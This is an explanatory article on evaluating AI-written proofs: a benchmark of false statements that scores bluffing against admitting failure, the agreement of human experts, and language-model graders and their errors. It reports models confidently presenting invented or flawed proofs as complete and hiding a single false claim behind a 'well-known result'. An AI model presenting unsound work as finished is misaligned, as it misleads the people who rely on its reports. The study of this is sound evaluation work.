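A response gets at most 1 point if its corrected statement directly contradicts the true one. For example, no finite nonabelian group of odd order has a commuting probability of 1/17, contrary to the earlier false claim. Suppose a response openly restricts that claim to groups with a trivial centre, and then claims to construct one. Admitting the change would normally earn 2 points, but the response gets 1 because such a group would still contradict the true statement. The restriction to n ≤ 39 in the table doesn't trigger the cap, because it is compatible with a composite value at n = 40.

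A model that always answers "I can't prove this" gets 2 points out of 3 every time, or 66.7%. On the earlier scale it would have scored 100%, because the maximum was 2 points and a response could earn both by either admitting failure or rejecting the statement. The new scale still rewards abstaining heavily, but it reserves a third of the marks for recognising that the statement is false.

### Results from August to October 2026

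| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| *Always abstaining* | *66.7%* | *66.7%* | *66.7%* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Of these five models, only GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 beat the abstention baseline. They were also the only two of 11 models to beat it on the September statements, where Muse Wonder scored 41.5% and Grok 4.7 scored 27.7%. No open model beat the baseline, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's August score had a margin of error of about 12 points, so its shortfall could be due to chance.

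Gemini 4 Argon's October score corresponds to an average of 1.19 points out of 3. At least 40% of its responses must therefore have earned 0 or 1 point, and the share is that low only if every response earned either 0 or 2. Being good at mathematics evidently doesn't stop a model from bluffing, since Gemini 4 Argon correctly answered 83.0% of that month's final-answer questions, slightly more than Opus 5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro answered only 45.7% of them correctly but did much better than Gemini 4 Argon on the false statements.

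None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August statements claimed a proof. It called the statement false in 77 and said that it could not prove it in the other 91, which comes to 81.9% without any caps. GPT-6.1 Sol's 106 responses in September consisted of 55 rejections, 49 admissions of failure and 2 claimed proofs, which gives exactly its score of 82.7%. A model can therefore score above 80% by recognising only about half of the false statements and admitting failure on nearly all the rest.

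Models from earlier in the year did far worse. On the March statements, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8%, even though the old scale gave full marks for abstaining. It did better when Dekoninck and colleagues asked whether each statement was true or false, correctly judging 60.7% of the false statements and 81.3% of the true originals. Its overall accuracy was 71.0%, or 0.42 after the correction for guessing. So the model had some ability to recognise false statements but seldom used it when asked only for a proof.

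Asking Gemini 3.1 Pro to criticise and revise its own proof up to twice raised its score to 34.8%. GLM 5.1 barely improved, from 12.1% to 12.5%. The main problem was that the models tried to repair their proofs instead of questioning the statement.

### Checking the judge

On 100 randomly chosen responses, the judge and a human gave the same score 95 times. Dekoninck and colleagues rechecked the five disagreements and found that the human had made a mistake in three.

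They also had three stronger models regrade the September responses. Each agreed with the original judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on at least 96.9% of the responses. Regrading changed the scores of ten of the 11 models by at most 2.3 percentage points. Muse Spark Open's score rose by 5.0 to 7.5 points because some of its answers were ambiguous or incomplete.

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 26.7% when it took the test itself, the lowest of the 11 models. Although it is so prone to bluffing, it can reliably identify other models' bluffs when it acts as the judge, which supports the basic idea of the test. The judge's instructions include the true statement, so it only has to understand what a response claims, not discover that the statement being tested is false.

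### What the points leave out

The judge is instructed not to assess the mathematics, so a response that rejects the statement earns 3 points even if its refutation is wrong. The earlier wrong answer about n² + n + 41, "false, because n = 39 gives a composite number", gets full marks. So does a response that says n = 40 is the only exception. That claim is wrong, since n = 41 is another exception, but it doesn't contradict the reference statement that some value is composite. This is equivalent to giving the verdict all the weight in the previous section's mixed score once a model rejects the statement.

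The scale doesn't reward partial progress either. An honest "I can't settle this" gets 2 points, however close the model came to a refutation.

Rating an admission of failure above a false proof makes sense for a test of honesty. A mathematician who reads "I couldn't prove this" loses almost no time, whereas finding the error in a convincing false proof may take days. But the test's designers choose how much credit an admission earns, and a mathematician who needs a counterexample would value a valid refutation much more than an admission.

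A more serious weakness is that every statement in the test is false, so a model that called everything false would score 100%. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether GPT-6.1 Sol was doing something like this by giving it the true counterparts of the 53 September statements, with two attempts at each.

| GPT-6.1 Sol's response | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a full proof | 2 | 70 |
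| Admits that its proof is incomplete | 49 | 34 |
| Rejects the statement | 55 | 2 |

The model clearly distinguishes true statements from false ones. If we count a claimed proof as a verdict of "true", the model gave the right verdict in 125 of 212 responses, the wrong one in 4 and none in 83. This is good evidence that its verdicts are reliable, but not that its arguments are, because the figures don't include how many of the 70 claimed proofs are valid.

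All four wrong verdicts came from one question, where the model cited a 1996 theorem that the source paper had just refuted. A careful mathematician could have made the same mistake. A proof that relies on a published but false theorem still scores 0 points, the same as one with invented steps.

Including true statements in the score would remove the reward for rejecting everything. With 3 points for a right verdict, 2 for admitting failure and 0 for a wrong verdict, a model would gain from giving a verdict only if it was more than two-thirds likely to be right. The judge still wouldn't need to check any mathematics unless the 3 points for a true statement required a valid proof.

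### When the grader has to notice the falsehood

An ordinary proof test can contain a false statement by accident. Two of the university-level problems in Gonzalez and colleagues' QEDBench turned out to be faulty. The benchmark's possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and 0.9 was enough to pass.

One abstract algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof relied on the false claim that K[x, y], the ring of polynomials in two variables over a field K, is a principal ideal domain, meaning that every ideal consists of the multiples of a single polynomial. The ideal of polynomials without a constant term is a counterexample, because it contains both x and y, and only constants divide both. The human expert gave the solution 0 and remarked that it did not identify the statement as false. Nearly all of the language-model graders gave 0.9 to invented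 proofs of this statement, and GPT-5.2 Pro called the argument in one "mathematically sound and well-structured".

Graders can also give credit for a construction that they judge to be impossible. Another problem asked for a rotationally symmetric Venn diagram made of n congruent convex polygons, which cannot exist for n ≥ 6. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview identified the diagram as impossible but still gave half marks to a solution that claimed to construct it. A human expert gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's solution 0.75 while noting that the construction appeared to be impossible.

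The second faulty problem was about minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges that connect all the vertices of a graph with the least total weight. It asked for a proof that a graph has only one such tree if and only if two properties hold, but one direction of this equivalence is false. A simpler statement with the same fault is that a graph has a unique minimum spanning tree if and only if all its edges have different weights. Different weights guarantee a unique tree, but the converse is false because a path with two edges of equal weight also has only one spanning tree.

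Some models gave a counterexample to the false half of the equivalence, and the language-model graders took off points for this. DeepSeek-V3 accepted one such counterexample as valid but gave the solution 0.75 because it had not proved the equivalence as stated. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave 0.9 for a similar reason, although it described the solution's insight as "superior to the flawed problem statement".

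Gonzalez and colleagues present these deductions as penalties for telling the truth. The reasons given for the deductions are bad, but the scores may still have been too high. DeepSeek-V3 praised the solution for showing that the second property alone is equivalent to having a unique tree. A human expert gave GPT-5 Pro only 0.25 for what appears to be the same answer, because this replacement claim is also false. If the two answers are the same, DeepSeek-V3 praised the solution's mistake while deducting marks for its correct part.

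That answer would probably get all 3 points under BrokenArXiv's rules, since it says that the statement is false and its replacement doesn't directly contradict the negation. The human grader's 0.25 also seems harsh for a solution that found the fault in the problem. GPT-5.2 Pro gave the same 0.25 to another response to this problem, a proof about dividing numbers into groups that was unrelated to spanning trees. A scheme that scored the two halves of the equivalence separately could give credit for the valid counterexample and none for the false replacement or the irrelevant proof.

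## How far expert graders agree, and why they differ

Most of the comparisons so far treated the human score as the correct one, but experts also disagree with one another. Two experts agree about nine times out of ten when they only have to mark a proof correct or incorrect, but they choose the same score much less often when they have several points to give. In one study, two gradings matched on fewer than a third of the solutions.

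### Measuring agreement

Suppose two graders score the same four proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. Grader A gives 0, 1, 6 and 7 points, and grader B gives 0, 2, 7 and 7.

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of submissions to which both graders give the same score. Here it is 2 of 4, or 50%. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the two scores,

MAE = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|,

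where xᵢ and yᵢ are the scores that A and B give to submission i, and n is the number of submissions. In the example it is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 points. The word "error" is a little misleading when both graders are human, since nobody knows which of them is right.

Two graders would sometimes agree even if they scored at random. If A gives the score k to a share pₖ of the submissions and B gives it to a share qₖ, their chance agreement is c = Σ pₖqₖ. Cohen's kappa subtracts this from the exact agreement a, and rescales the result so that perfect agreement is 1:

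κ = (a − c)/(1 − c).

In the example, A and B each give 0 points to a quarter of the proofs. A gives 7 points to a quarter of them, and B to half. They have no other score in common, so c = 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.19 and κ = 0.38.

That is a low figure for two graders who never differ by more than one point. It is low because κ counts every difference as a complete disagreement, whether it is 6 against 7 or 0 against 7. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) uses the squared distance between the scores instead:

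QWK = 1 − M/C.

M is the average of (xᵢ − yᵢ)². C is the average squared difference between each of A's scores and every one of B's scores, including those for other submissions. Here M = 0.5 and C = 19, so QWK = 1 − M/C = 0.97. The same scores give a kappa of 0.38 or 0.97 depending on the version used, so a paper needs to specify which kappa it reports.

The formula for κ also works backwards. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, had mathematicians grade AI solutions to research-level problems from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). Several people graded the answers to 18 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of scores. Exact agreement was 56.2% and κ was 0.40. Solving for the chance agreement gives

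c = (a − κ)/(1 − κ) = (0.562 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.27.

So the graders would have agreed on about 27% of the answers by chance, close to the 25% expected if they had picked each of the four scores at random with equal probability.

Kappa (κ) can be low even when graders agree often, if one score is very common. Two graders who each rejected 95% of proofs at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them, but their κ would be 0. In a medical study, *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts agreed on 75% of one set of 40 answers about patients, but κ was only 0.34 because 72.5% of the answers were "false".

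### What the studies found

Several other studies have had two or more people grade the same proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges label about 10% of the 5,062 proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) had three experienced university teachers grade the same 110 proofs. Five models had written these proofs for 11 graduate-level graph theory problems, using two prompts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two annotators score 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems.

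Two more studies come from university teaching. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) used 65 solutions to first-year exercises, written by three students, some with deliberate mistakes. One marker graded all 65 and two others graded half each, giving two complete gradings to compare. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), three graduate and three undergraduate teaching assistants graded 30 submissions to a five-part proof question. One graduate and one undergraduate graded each submission, choosing a description from a fixed list for each part.

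| Study | Scale | Same score | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | 90.4% | – | – |
| Nader and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | – | – | κ from 0.48 to 0.83 |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | List of descriptions | 86.7% | – | – |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 0 to 3 | 56.2% | 89.6% | κ = 0.40 |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 0 to 7 | 58% | 85% | QWK = 0.76 |
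| Gohr and colleagues | 0 to 5 | 32.3% | 72.3% | – |

Agreeing on one of eight scores is harder than agreeing on one of two, but the length of the scale doesn't explain all the disagreement. Agreement is lowest on the easiest mathematics, which was graded on a scale of only six marks. Gohr and colleagues report a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.08 and a mean squared difference of 2.12 between the two marks given to each solution. If all the marks were whole numbers, only one breakdown fits these figures: 21 solutions got the same mark twice, 26 got marks one point apart, 10 two points apart and 8 three points apart. On this scale, three points can separate a solution with major errors from a complete one.

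The annotators of the USAMO solutions agreed much more closely. Their figures imply that they gave 28 of the 48 solutions (58%) the same score and differed by one point on 13, by two on 4 and by more on 3. But these solutions were unusually easy to grade consistently. Ospanov and colleagues, who also collected the data themselves, started from correct reference solutions, chose a target score at random and planted errors to match particular deductions in the marking scheme. The annotators rarely had to decide what an unexpected step was worth, as graders of real AI proofs must, so 58% is probably too high for ordinary proofs.

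A second set of solutions from the same study shows why one statistic isn't enough. A language model had planted errors in these solutions, and two experts graded 50 of them. The experts gave the same score 51% of the time, less often than on the first set, but their scores never differed by more than a point. The root mean square difference (the square root of M) fell from 1.09 points to 0.70. QWK barely changed, at 0.78, because the scores in the second set varied less, so the differences expected by chance were smaller too.

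For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge mislabels about 5% of the proofs. Two judges agree on 90.4% of the proofs, which happens when both are right or both are wrong. If they have the same error rate p and their errors are independent, then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 0.05. Each judge's error rate is half the disagreement rate, or 4.8%, plus the share of proofs that both judges get wrong. Under independence that share is only 0.3%, which seems optimistic because a flaw that is hard for one judge to see is probably hard for the other. If both judges missed the same flaw in 4% of the proofs, each would have an error rate of almost 9%, and they would still agree 90.4% of the time.

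The results for GTBench may be about as good as those for the Corpus, although they look worse. With the plain prompt, the average κ was 0.68, and the evaluators accepted about a quarter of the proofs. At that acceptance rate, chance agreement is about 63%, so a κ of 0.68 means that two evaluators agreed on roughly 88% of the proofs.

GTBench's grading procedure also created some disagreement. The evaluators first gave each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, then each decided separately how to turn those scores into "correct" or "incorrect". Two evaluators could therefore both give a proof 0.5 and still record opposite verdicts. Nader and colleagues list differing boundaries for partial credit as one of the main causes of disagreement.

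### Agreement on the result and on the reasoning

Graders in IMProofBench also answered eight yes/no questions about each response. They agreed on whether the end result was correct in 93.7% of comparisons, on whether the model understood the problem in 81.5%, and on whether it made useful progress in 75.9%. They agreed less often on whether the response contained invented facts (74.4%) or faulty logic (66.7%).

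Two graders who say "yes" equally often agree by chance at least half the time, so the last figure, 66.7%, corresponds to a κ of at most 0.33. For the end result, κ could be as high as 0.87. Schmitt and colleagues also leave out every comparison in which a grader chose "Not Sure" or "N/A", and including those would presumably lower the agreement.

Graders agree more easily on the result because they can usually compare it with the reference solution in seconds, while faulty logic could be anywhere in the text. So, in the notation used earlier, different graders would nearly always record the same D, but not always the same V.

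The graders agreed even less on what kind of error a response contained than on how good it was. Part of the reason may be that they defined the categories differently. The grading form has a space where graders can note their own criteria, with the example of counting errors with matrices as calculation errors and errors of theory as logical errors. Another grader could reasonably classify them the other way around. A benchmark's statistics on error types are therefore less reliable than its scores.

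### Missed errors and differences over how serious they are

Two graders can give different scores because one missed an error, or because both saw it but disagree about how much it matters.

In the Open Proof Corpus, most disagreements occurred because one judge had overlooked an error. The teaching assistants in the study by Mahinpei and colleagues also often disagreed because one of them had missed something. They agreed on 86.7% of answers overall, but on 100% of those to the second part of the question and only 70% of those to the fourth.

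An earlier study by Moore, which Gohr and colleagues summarise, found the opposite pattern. Four mathematics professors graded six undergraduate proofs, and their marks varied significantly. The variation came more from different views of how serious a mistake was than from straightforward errors in assessing the proofs.

The two findings are compatible. An undergraduate proof is often short enough for a professor to find every flaw, which leaves only the size of the deduction to disagree about. In a long olympiad proof, finding the flaw takes much of the grader's effort. A correct/incorrect label also hides many disagreements about severity, because a judge who would deduct four points and one who would deduct seven both mark the proof incorrect.

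Suppose a student uses the earlier induction on the difference 3n(n + 1) to prove that 6 divides n³ − n, but forgets to check the first case, n = 1. Two professors agree on what is missing but deduct different amounts. The first deducts one point, since the missing check is just 1³ − 1 = 0. The second deducts four, because an induction without a first case proves nothing. The same argument would "prove" that 6 divides n³ − n + 1, which is never true.

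Marking criteria often leave this judgement to the grader. In the final criteria of Gohr and colleagues, a solution with "major errors" gets 2 marks, one with "significant errors or gaps" gets 3, and one with "minor mistakes" gets 4. In QEDBench, a proof gets 0.9 if its flaw is an oversight, such as a fact the model failed to explain, and 0.75 if the flaw is a small logical error. A true step with a bad reason could count as either, and because 0.9 is the pass mark, the grader's choice can decide whether the proof passes.

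Graders also differ in how much detail they expect. The teaching assistants let students skip steps that the course treated as routine. An equally careful grader from another university might deduct points for skipping the same steps because they aren't routine there.

### What the grader knows

Schmitt and colleagues examined the disagreements in IMProofBench and found that the second grader was sometimes unaware of a result the model had cited, and so marked the solution as incorrect even though the result existed and applied. This may explain some of the 15 pairs of scores that were at least two points apart on the four-point scale.

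In the benchmark itself, each question's author grades the answers and is less likely to make this mistake. The 56.2% agreement may therefore underestimate how reliable the official scores are. Even so, one of the benchmark's graders admitted to not knowing a correct approach that the models had used, "even though it is relatively fundamental".

Gaps in a grader's knowledge are especially likely to affect the grades of research-level proofs. First Proof's decision on solution 8A showed that a grade can depend on whether the referees happen to know how to prove a missing step.

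Unfamiliar methods cause a similar problem even when the proof cites nothing obscure. A grader who knows the standard proof can check it against a list of familiar steps, but has to work through a new approach line by line. Gonzalez and colleagues told their experts to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever its method, but still warn that their scores may undercount valid non-standard proofs.

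### Proofs that hide their mistakes

A student who doesn't know how to finish a proof often writes something visibly confused, but language models tend to write equally fluently whether or not they are right. Schmitt and colleagues found that a flawed response typically contains just one false claim or convenient assumption that makes the problem much easier. The model presents it confidently, for example as a consequence of a "well-known result", so a grader who reads quickly can easily accept it.

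Comparing several responses doesn't always help, because different models sometimes take the same shortcut. A grader who sees it in three responses may conclude that it is a standard step.

A proof's length can hide a mistake, just as a confident tone can. In GTBench, GPT-5's proofs averaged 243 words with the plain prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's averaged 3,976. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the averages rose to 310 and 7,611. The evaluators reported trouble finding the core argument in Gemini's responses.

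The average κ between evaluators was also lower with the step-by-step prompt (0.61, compared with 0.68), but this is weak evidence that length causes disagreement. One pair's κ fell from 0.77 to 0.48, and another's rose from 0.69 to 0.83. With only 55 proofs per prompt, some of these changes are probably due to chance.

### Fatigue and cost

The 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus finished their work in four weeks, each grading an average of about 15 proofs a day, including second gradings. At 20 minutes a proof, this would mean five hours of close reading every day, weekends included. Dekoninck and colleagues say that judges can't spend hours on each problem. Fatigue very likely contributed to the errors they overlooked, although the agreement figures can't separate it from ordinary carelessness.

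The experts who wrote older IMProofBench questions might not have time to grade new models, so Schmitt and colleagues estimate any missing scores statistically. Their method assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each question, and uses these to predict the score the model would have received. The published averages therefore mix real grades with predicted ones.

### Remedies

Marking schemes are the most common remedy, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Gohr and colleagues wrote four versions of theirs. The first had overlapping criteria, which made neighbouring marks hard to tell apart, so the second gave each mark separate criteria. These changes are sensible, but the low agreement in this study shows that a scheme doesn't guarantee consistent marks.

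A trial run can expose ambiguities in a grading scheme. Before the main grading of the Open Proof Corpus, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, and roughly 35% of the proofs had two judges. Dekoninck and colleagues used the disagreements to clarify the instructions. A coordinator later reviewed new disagreements and found that most came from overlooked errors, which better instructions could not have prevented.

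Another grader can catch some of those errors. In QEDBench, two experts graded each problem whenever possible, and a third settled their disagreements. This is partly why the project needed 48 experts and more than 1,000 hours.

If each judge independently mislabels 5% of proofs, two judges disagree on 9.5% of them, and this method needs a third opinion only for those. The final label is wrong only if at least two judges are wrong, which happens for about 0.7% of proofs. The method therefore removes about six in seven of the errors a single judge would make, for a little more than twice the work. It does not catch flaws that every judge misses, and it removes fewer errors if judges tend to miss the same flaws.

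A benchmark shouldn't measure graders' reliability by comparing their original scores with the scores they reconciled afterward, because the reconciled scores come from the originals. In the undergraduate study, both sets of original scores were much closer to the reconciled scores than to each other. Gohr and colleagues rightly leave out the comparisons with the reconciled scores.

Choosing graders with the right knowledge should help with unfamiliar results. Gonzalez and colleagues assigned problems only to experts who had published in the relevant field. In the Open Proof Corpus, only judges with the necessary background graded undergraduate-level problems, and any judge could decline a proof that was too complex or convoluted. Letting judges decline proofs probably raises agreement partly by removing the hardest ones from the data.

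Most of these projects also hide which model wrote a proof. IMProofBench labels the responses "Answer A", "Answer B" and so on, in a different order for each grader, and reveals the models only after the grader has finished a question. This prevents graders from favouring a model by name, but it doesn't make a difficult step easier to judge. The labels may not always hide the model, since a grader who has read several 4,000-word answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would probably recognise the next one.

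Marking a proof "uncertain" takes little effort, but it catches few grading mistakes. Judges of the Open Proof Corpus applied the label to fewer than 3% of the proofs, while pairs of judges disagreed on almost 10%. Even if every uncertain proof had led to a disagreement, at least two thirds of the disagreements would have involved proofs that nobody flagged. One would expect this if most grading mistakes are oversights, since judges who miss an error in a proof don't know that they should be uncertain.

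The most direct way to deal with overlooked errors is to point graders to suspicious steps. After their judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving them summaries in which OpenAI's o4-mini listed each proof's possible gaps and errors but gave no verdict. The judges said the summaries made them much faster and better at finding errors.

Judges who read the summaries might start to copy the model's opinion. To check for this, the researchers compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the human labels before and after they added the summaries. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries introduced no bias. The result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a small effect or show whether the judges agreed with one another more often afterwards. As a sensible precaution, the researchers left out the summaries in the experiments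 where o4-mini itself chose the best proof.

### What grading noise does to a ranking

Disagreement between graders matters most when a benchmark has few problems. An example would be a six-problem competition in which one person scores each solution out of 7, and the graders are as consistent as Ospanov and colleagues' annotators, whose scores on the first set of solutions differed by 1.09 points (root mean square).

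Treat each score as the solution's true score plus a random error. If the two graders' errors are independent and have the same variance σ², the difference between their scores has variance 2σ². A single grader's typical error is then

σ = 1.09/√2 ≈ 0.77 points.

Averaging over six problems reduces the typical error in a model's mean score to 0.77/√6 ≈ 0.31 points. The difference between two models' mean scores includes both models' errors, so its typical error is √2 times as large, or about 0.44 points. This is equivalent to about 2.7 points on the 42-point total.

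If the errors roughly follow a normal distribution, two models with equally good proofs would score more than 2.7 points apart about one time in three. Grading noise would be an unlikely explanation only for a lead of about 5 points or more. Having two people grade every solution would lower the error in the difference from 0.44 to 0.31 points per problem. Using 60 problems instead of six, still with one grader per solution, would lower it to 0.14.

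The assumption of equal errors is doubtful even for these annotators. Their average scores were almost the same and their scores had a correlation of 0.89, yet QWK was only 0.76. If these figures describe the same 48 pairs, the standard deviation of one annotator's scores must have been about 1.8 times the other's. Typical errors of 0.5 points for one annotator and 0.97 for the other would produce the same typical difference between their scores, 1.09 points, as errors of 0.77 for both.

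The errors are also less evenly distributed than the calculation suggests, with the three largest disagreements accounting for about half of the total squared difference. Most solutions get nearly the right score, but occasionally a grader misjudges one badly. A three-point error on one problem changes a model's average over six problems by half a point, which can easily reverse the order of two models.

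The calculation also assumes that the errors on different problems are independent. They aren't if a strict person grades all of one model's solutions and a lenient person grades all of another's. It is better for the same person to grade every model's solution to a given problem, as in IMProofBench, because that person's general strictness then affects all the models about equally.

Scores depend on the choice of problems as well as on grading noise. For the 62 IMProofBench questions that Schmitt and colleagues analysed, the choice of questions alone gives standard errors of about seven percentage points for the five leading models. GPT-5.4 completely solved an estimated 49% of the problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%, so another set of problems could easily reverse their order.

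Grading more problems reduces both kinds of noise, but not a bias that all graders share. If every grader tends to give fluently written proofs an extra half point, a fluent model's average score per problem will stay about half a point too high, however many problems are added. Agreement statistics won't reveal this, because a shared bias doesn't make graders disagree.

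## Grading by language models and proof checkers

A language-model grader receives a prompt with the problem, the submission and scoring instructions. The prompt can also include a reference solution and a marking scheme. The model outputs a score, usually after an explanation, and a program extracts the score. This costs far less than paying an expert for 45 minutes, and fatigue doesn't affect the model's scores. But the scores are useful only if they resemble an expert's.

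### What the grader needs to see

Ma and colleagues tried six models as graders on ProofBench and compared their scores with the experts'. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, and the table shows how its accuracy depended on the prompt. Bias is the grader's average score minus the experts', so a positive bias means the grader was more lenient than the experts.

| Added to the problem and the proof | Mean absolute error (points out of 7) | Bias |
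|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Most of the leniency was toward bad proofs. With nothing added, o3 scored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too high. A grader that isn't given the requirements for a complete proof can't easily judge how much is missing. In the attempt to prove that 6 divides n³ − n, for example, the factorisation and the argument for divisibility by 2 are correct, and the five checked values look like support for divisibility by 3. A marking scheme assigns three points to proving divisibility by 3 and none to checking values.

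The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. GPT-4o was off by 2.20 points when given both the marking scheme and the reference solution, which is worse than o3 with neither. For every model except o3, adding the reference solution to the marking scheme made the scores less accurate. Weaker models may compare the proof with the reference too literally, or lose track of a longer prompt.

The graders matched the experts more closely because both used the same marking schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its agreement with the experts fell, even when the same model had written both schemes. A grader with its own scheme would therefore have an error larger than 0.96 points.

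### Combining several runs

The same model can give the same proof different scores on different runs. Suppose five runs give 2, 3, 3, 3 and 7 points. The single high score raises the mean to 3.6 but doesn't affect the median or the most common score, which are both 3.

Ma and colleagues' final grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 runs, each given the reference solution and marking scheme. Its mean absolute error is 0.926 points, compared with an average of 0.981 for the single runs. It comes within a point of the expert score on 77.7% of the proofs. On proofs graded by more than one human expert, two experts came within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

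ProofGrader, the grader behind the best-of-16 result mentioned at the start, closed 78% of the gap between selection by a pass/fail grader and selection by the experts' own scores. It also beat two methods in which o3 compares proofs in pairs, a knockout tournament and a round robin. These results suggest that an average error of almost a point does little harm when the task is to pick a good proof from a batch.

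Extra runs can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. *AdvancedMathBench* trained a model with 35 billion parameters to check university-level proofs, and accepts a proof only if all eight of the model's runs accept it. With one run, the model accepted 81.4% of valid proofs. If the runs were independent, all eight would accept only 0.814⁸, or about 19%, of valid proofs. In fact all eight accepted 79.4%, so the runs nearly always agreed about valid proofs, including the ones they wrongly rejected. The rule still helped with invalid proofs, raising the share rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%.

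Varying the prompt makes the judgements from different runs more independent. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* combines twelve runs, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, such as one for checking how the proof uses known theorems. A proof passes if at least eight runs accept it. On ProofBench, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs) from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored with an ordinary prompt.

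### ProofGrader's mistakes

Ma and colleagues inspected 50 solutions on which at least two of ProofGrader's five runs differed from the experts' scores by two points or more. ProofGrader scored too high about as often as too low.

ProofGrader gave too many points to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated techniques, such as a custom transformation, even when their central claims were false. It also treated fatal errors as missing explanations. Suppose a proof that n² + n + 41 is always prime begins, "It suffices to check n < 40". A grader might take off a point for insufficient justification, but the step is false and cannot be justified, and the rest of the proof depends on it.

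When ProofGrader's scores were too low, it had made mistakes typical of an inexperienced human marker. It penalised an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, deducted points twice for one flaw, or required reasons for tiny steps.

A related failure is that the grader inadvertently repairs the proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* describes a case in which GPT-OSS-120B found a gap, invented the missing argument and accepted the proof. One of the specialised prompts makes use of this tendency by having the model repair the proof and then reject it if the repairs were not trivial. First Proof's referees used a similar test to separate minor revisions from major ones.

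Evidence that models favour their own proofs is mixed. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average and DeepSeek-R1 scored its own 0.99 too high, while o3 scored its own 0.37 too low. But DeepSeek-R1 also scored Gemini's proofs 0.96 points too high, so graders in general seem to overrate Gemini's proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favouritism within model families after allowing for proof quality and each grader's strictness.

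### Accurate rankings from inaccurate grades

ProofAutoGrader, which Luong and colleagues built for IMO-ProofBench, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the submission, a reference solution and the grading guidelines. They used it to grade 840 solutions by 14 models and compared each model's average grade with the average human experts gave it. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal Google systems, it was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

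Grades for single proofs are much less reliable. In a separate test, Luong and colleagues gave models only a problem and a solution, and asked them to grade the solution as "correct", "almost", "partial" or "incorrect". The best model, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The lack of reference solutions and grading guidelines explains part of the difference, and averaging explains much of the rest. As with human graders, independent errors largely cancel in an average, so a typical error of two points per proof shrinks to 2/√30 ≈ 0.37 points over 30 proofs.

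ProofAutoGrader most often confused "incorrect" with "partial". These grades are worth 0 and 1 points on its scale, so the mistake has little effect on an average score. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether a failed proof contains anything useful, which is the purpose of partial credit.

A grader can also have a large bias despite a high correlation with the experts. If it gave every solution two points more than the experts did, the correlation would be perfect. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which graded 385 olympiad solutions without reference solutions. The study discarded most of the solutions with a human score of 0 because they would have dominated the results. On the rest, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the human scores but differed from them by an average of 2.32 points. Giving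 every solution the average human score would have produced a smaller average error, 1.87 points.

The model recognised good solutions fairly well but gave too much credit to those that deserved 0 to 4 points. To correct this, *RefGrader* uses a workflow of five steps:

1. Sort the known solutions to the problem into groups by approach.
2. Find the group most similar to the submission.
3. Break that solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
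4. Divide the seven points among them.
5. Look for errors and contradictions in the submission, then award the points.

The workflow agreed with the human grades better than the single prompt did. Fixed marking schemes also tend to give no partial credit to an unfinished proof that takes an unusual route. Choosing the reference solution after seeing the submission addresses this problem, but only if someone has already published a solution along that route.

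### Choosing a grade by trial

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models as graders, mainly on the 48 USAMO 2025 solutions in which they had planted errors. No model used in the ordinary way reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.70 with the human scores, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without either document, the best model reached only 0.53. The two human annotators had a QWK of 0.76 with each other.

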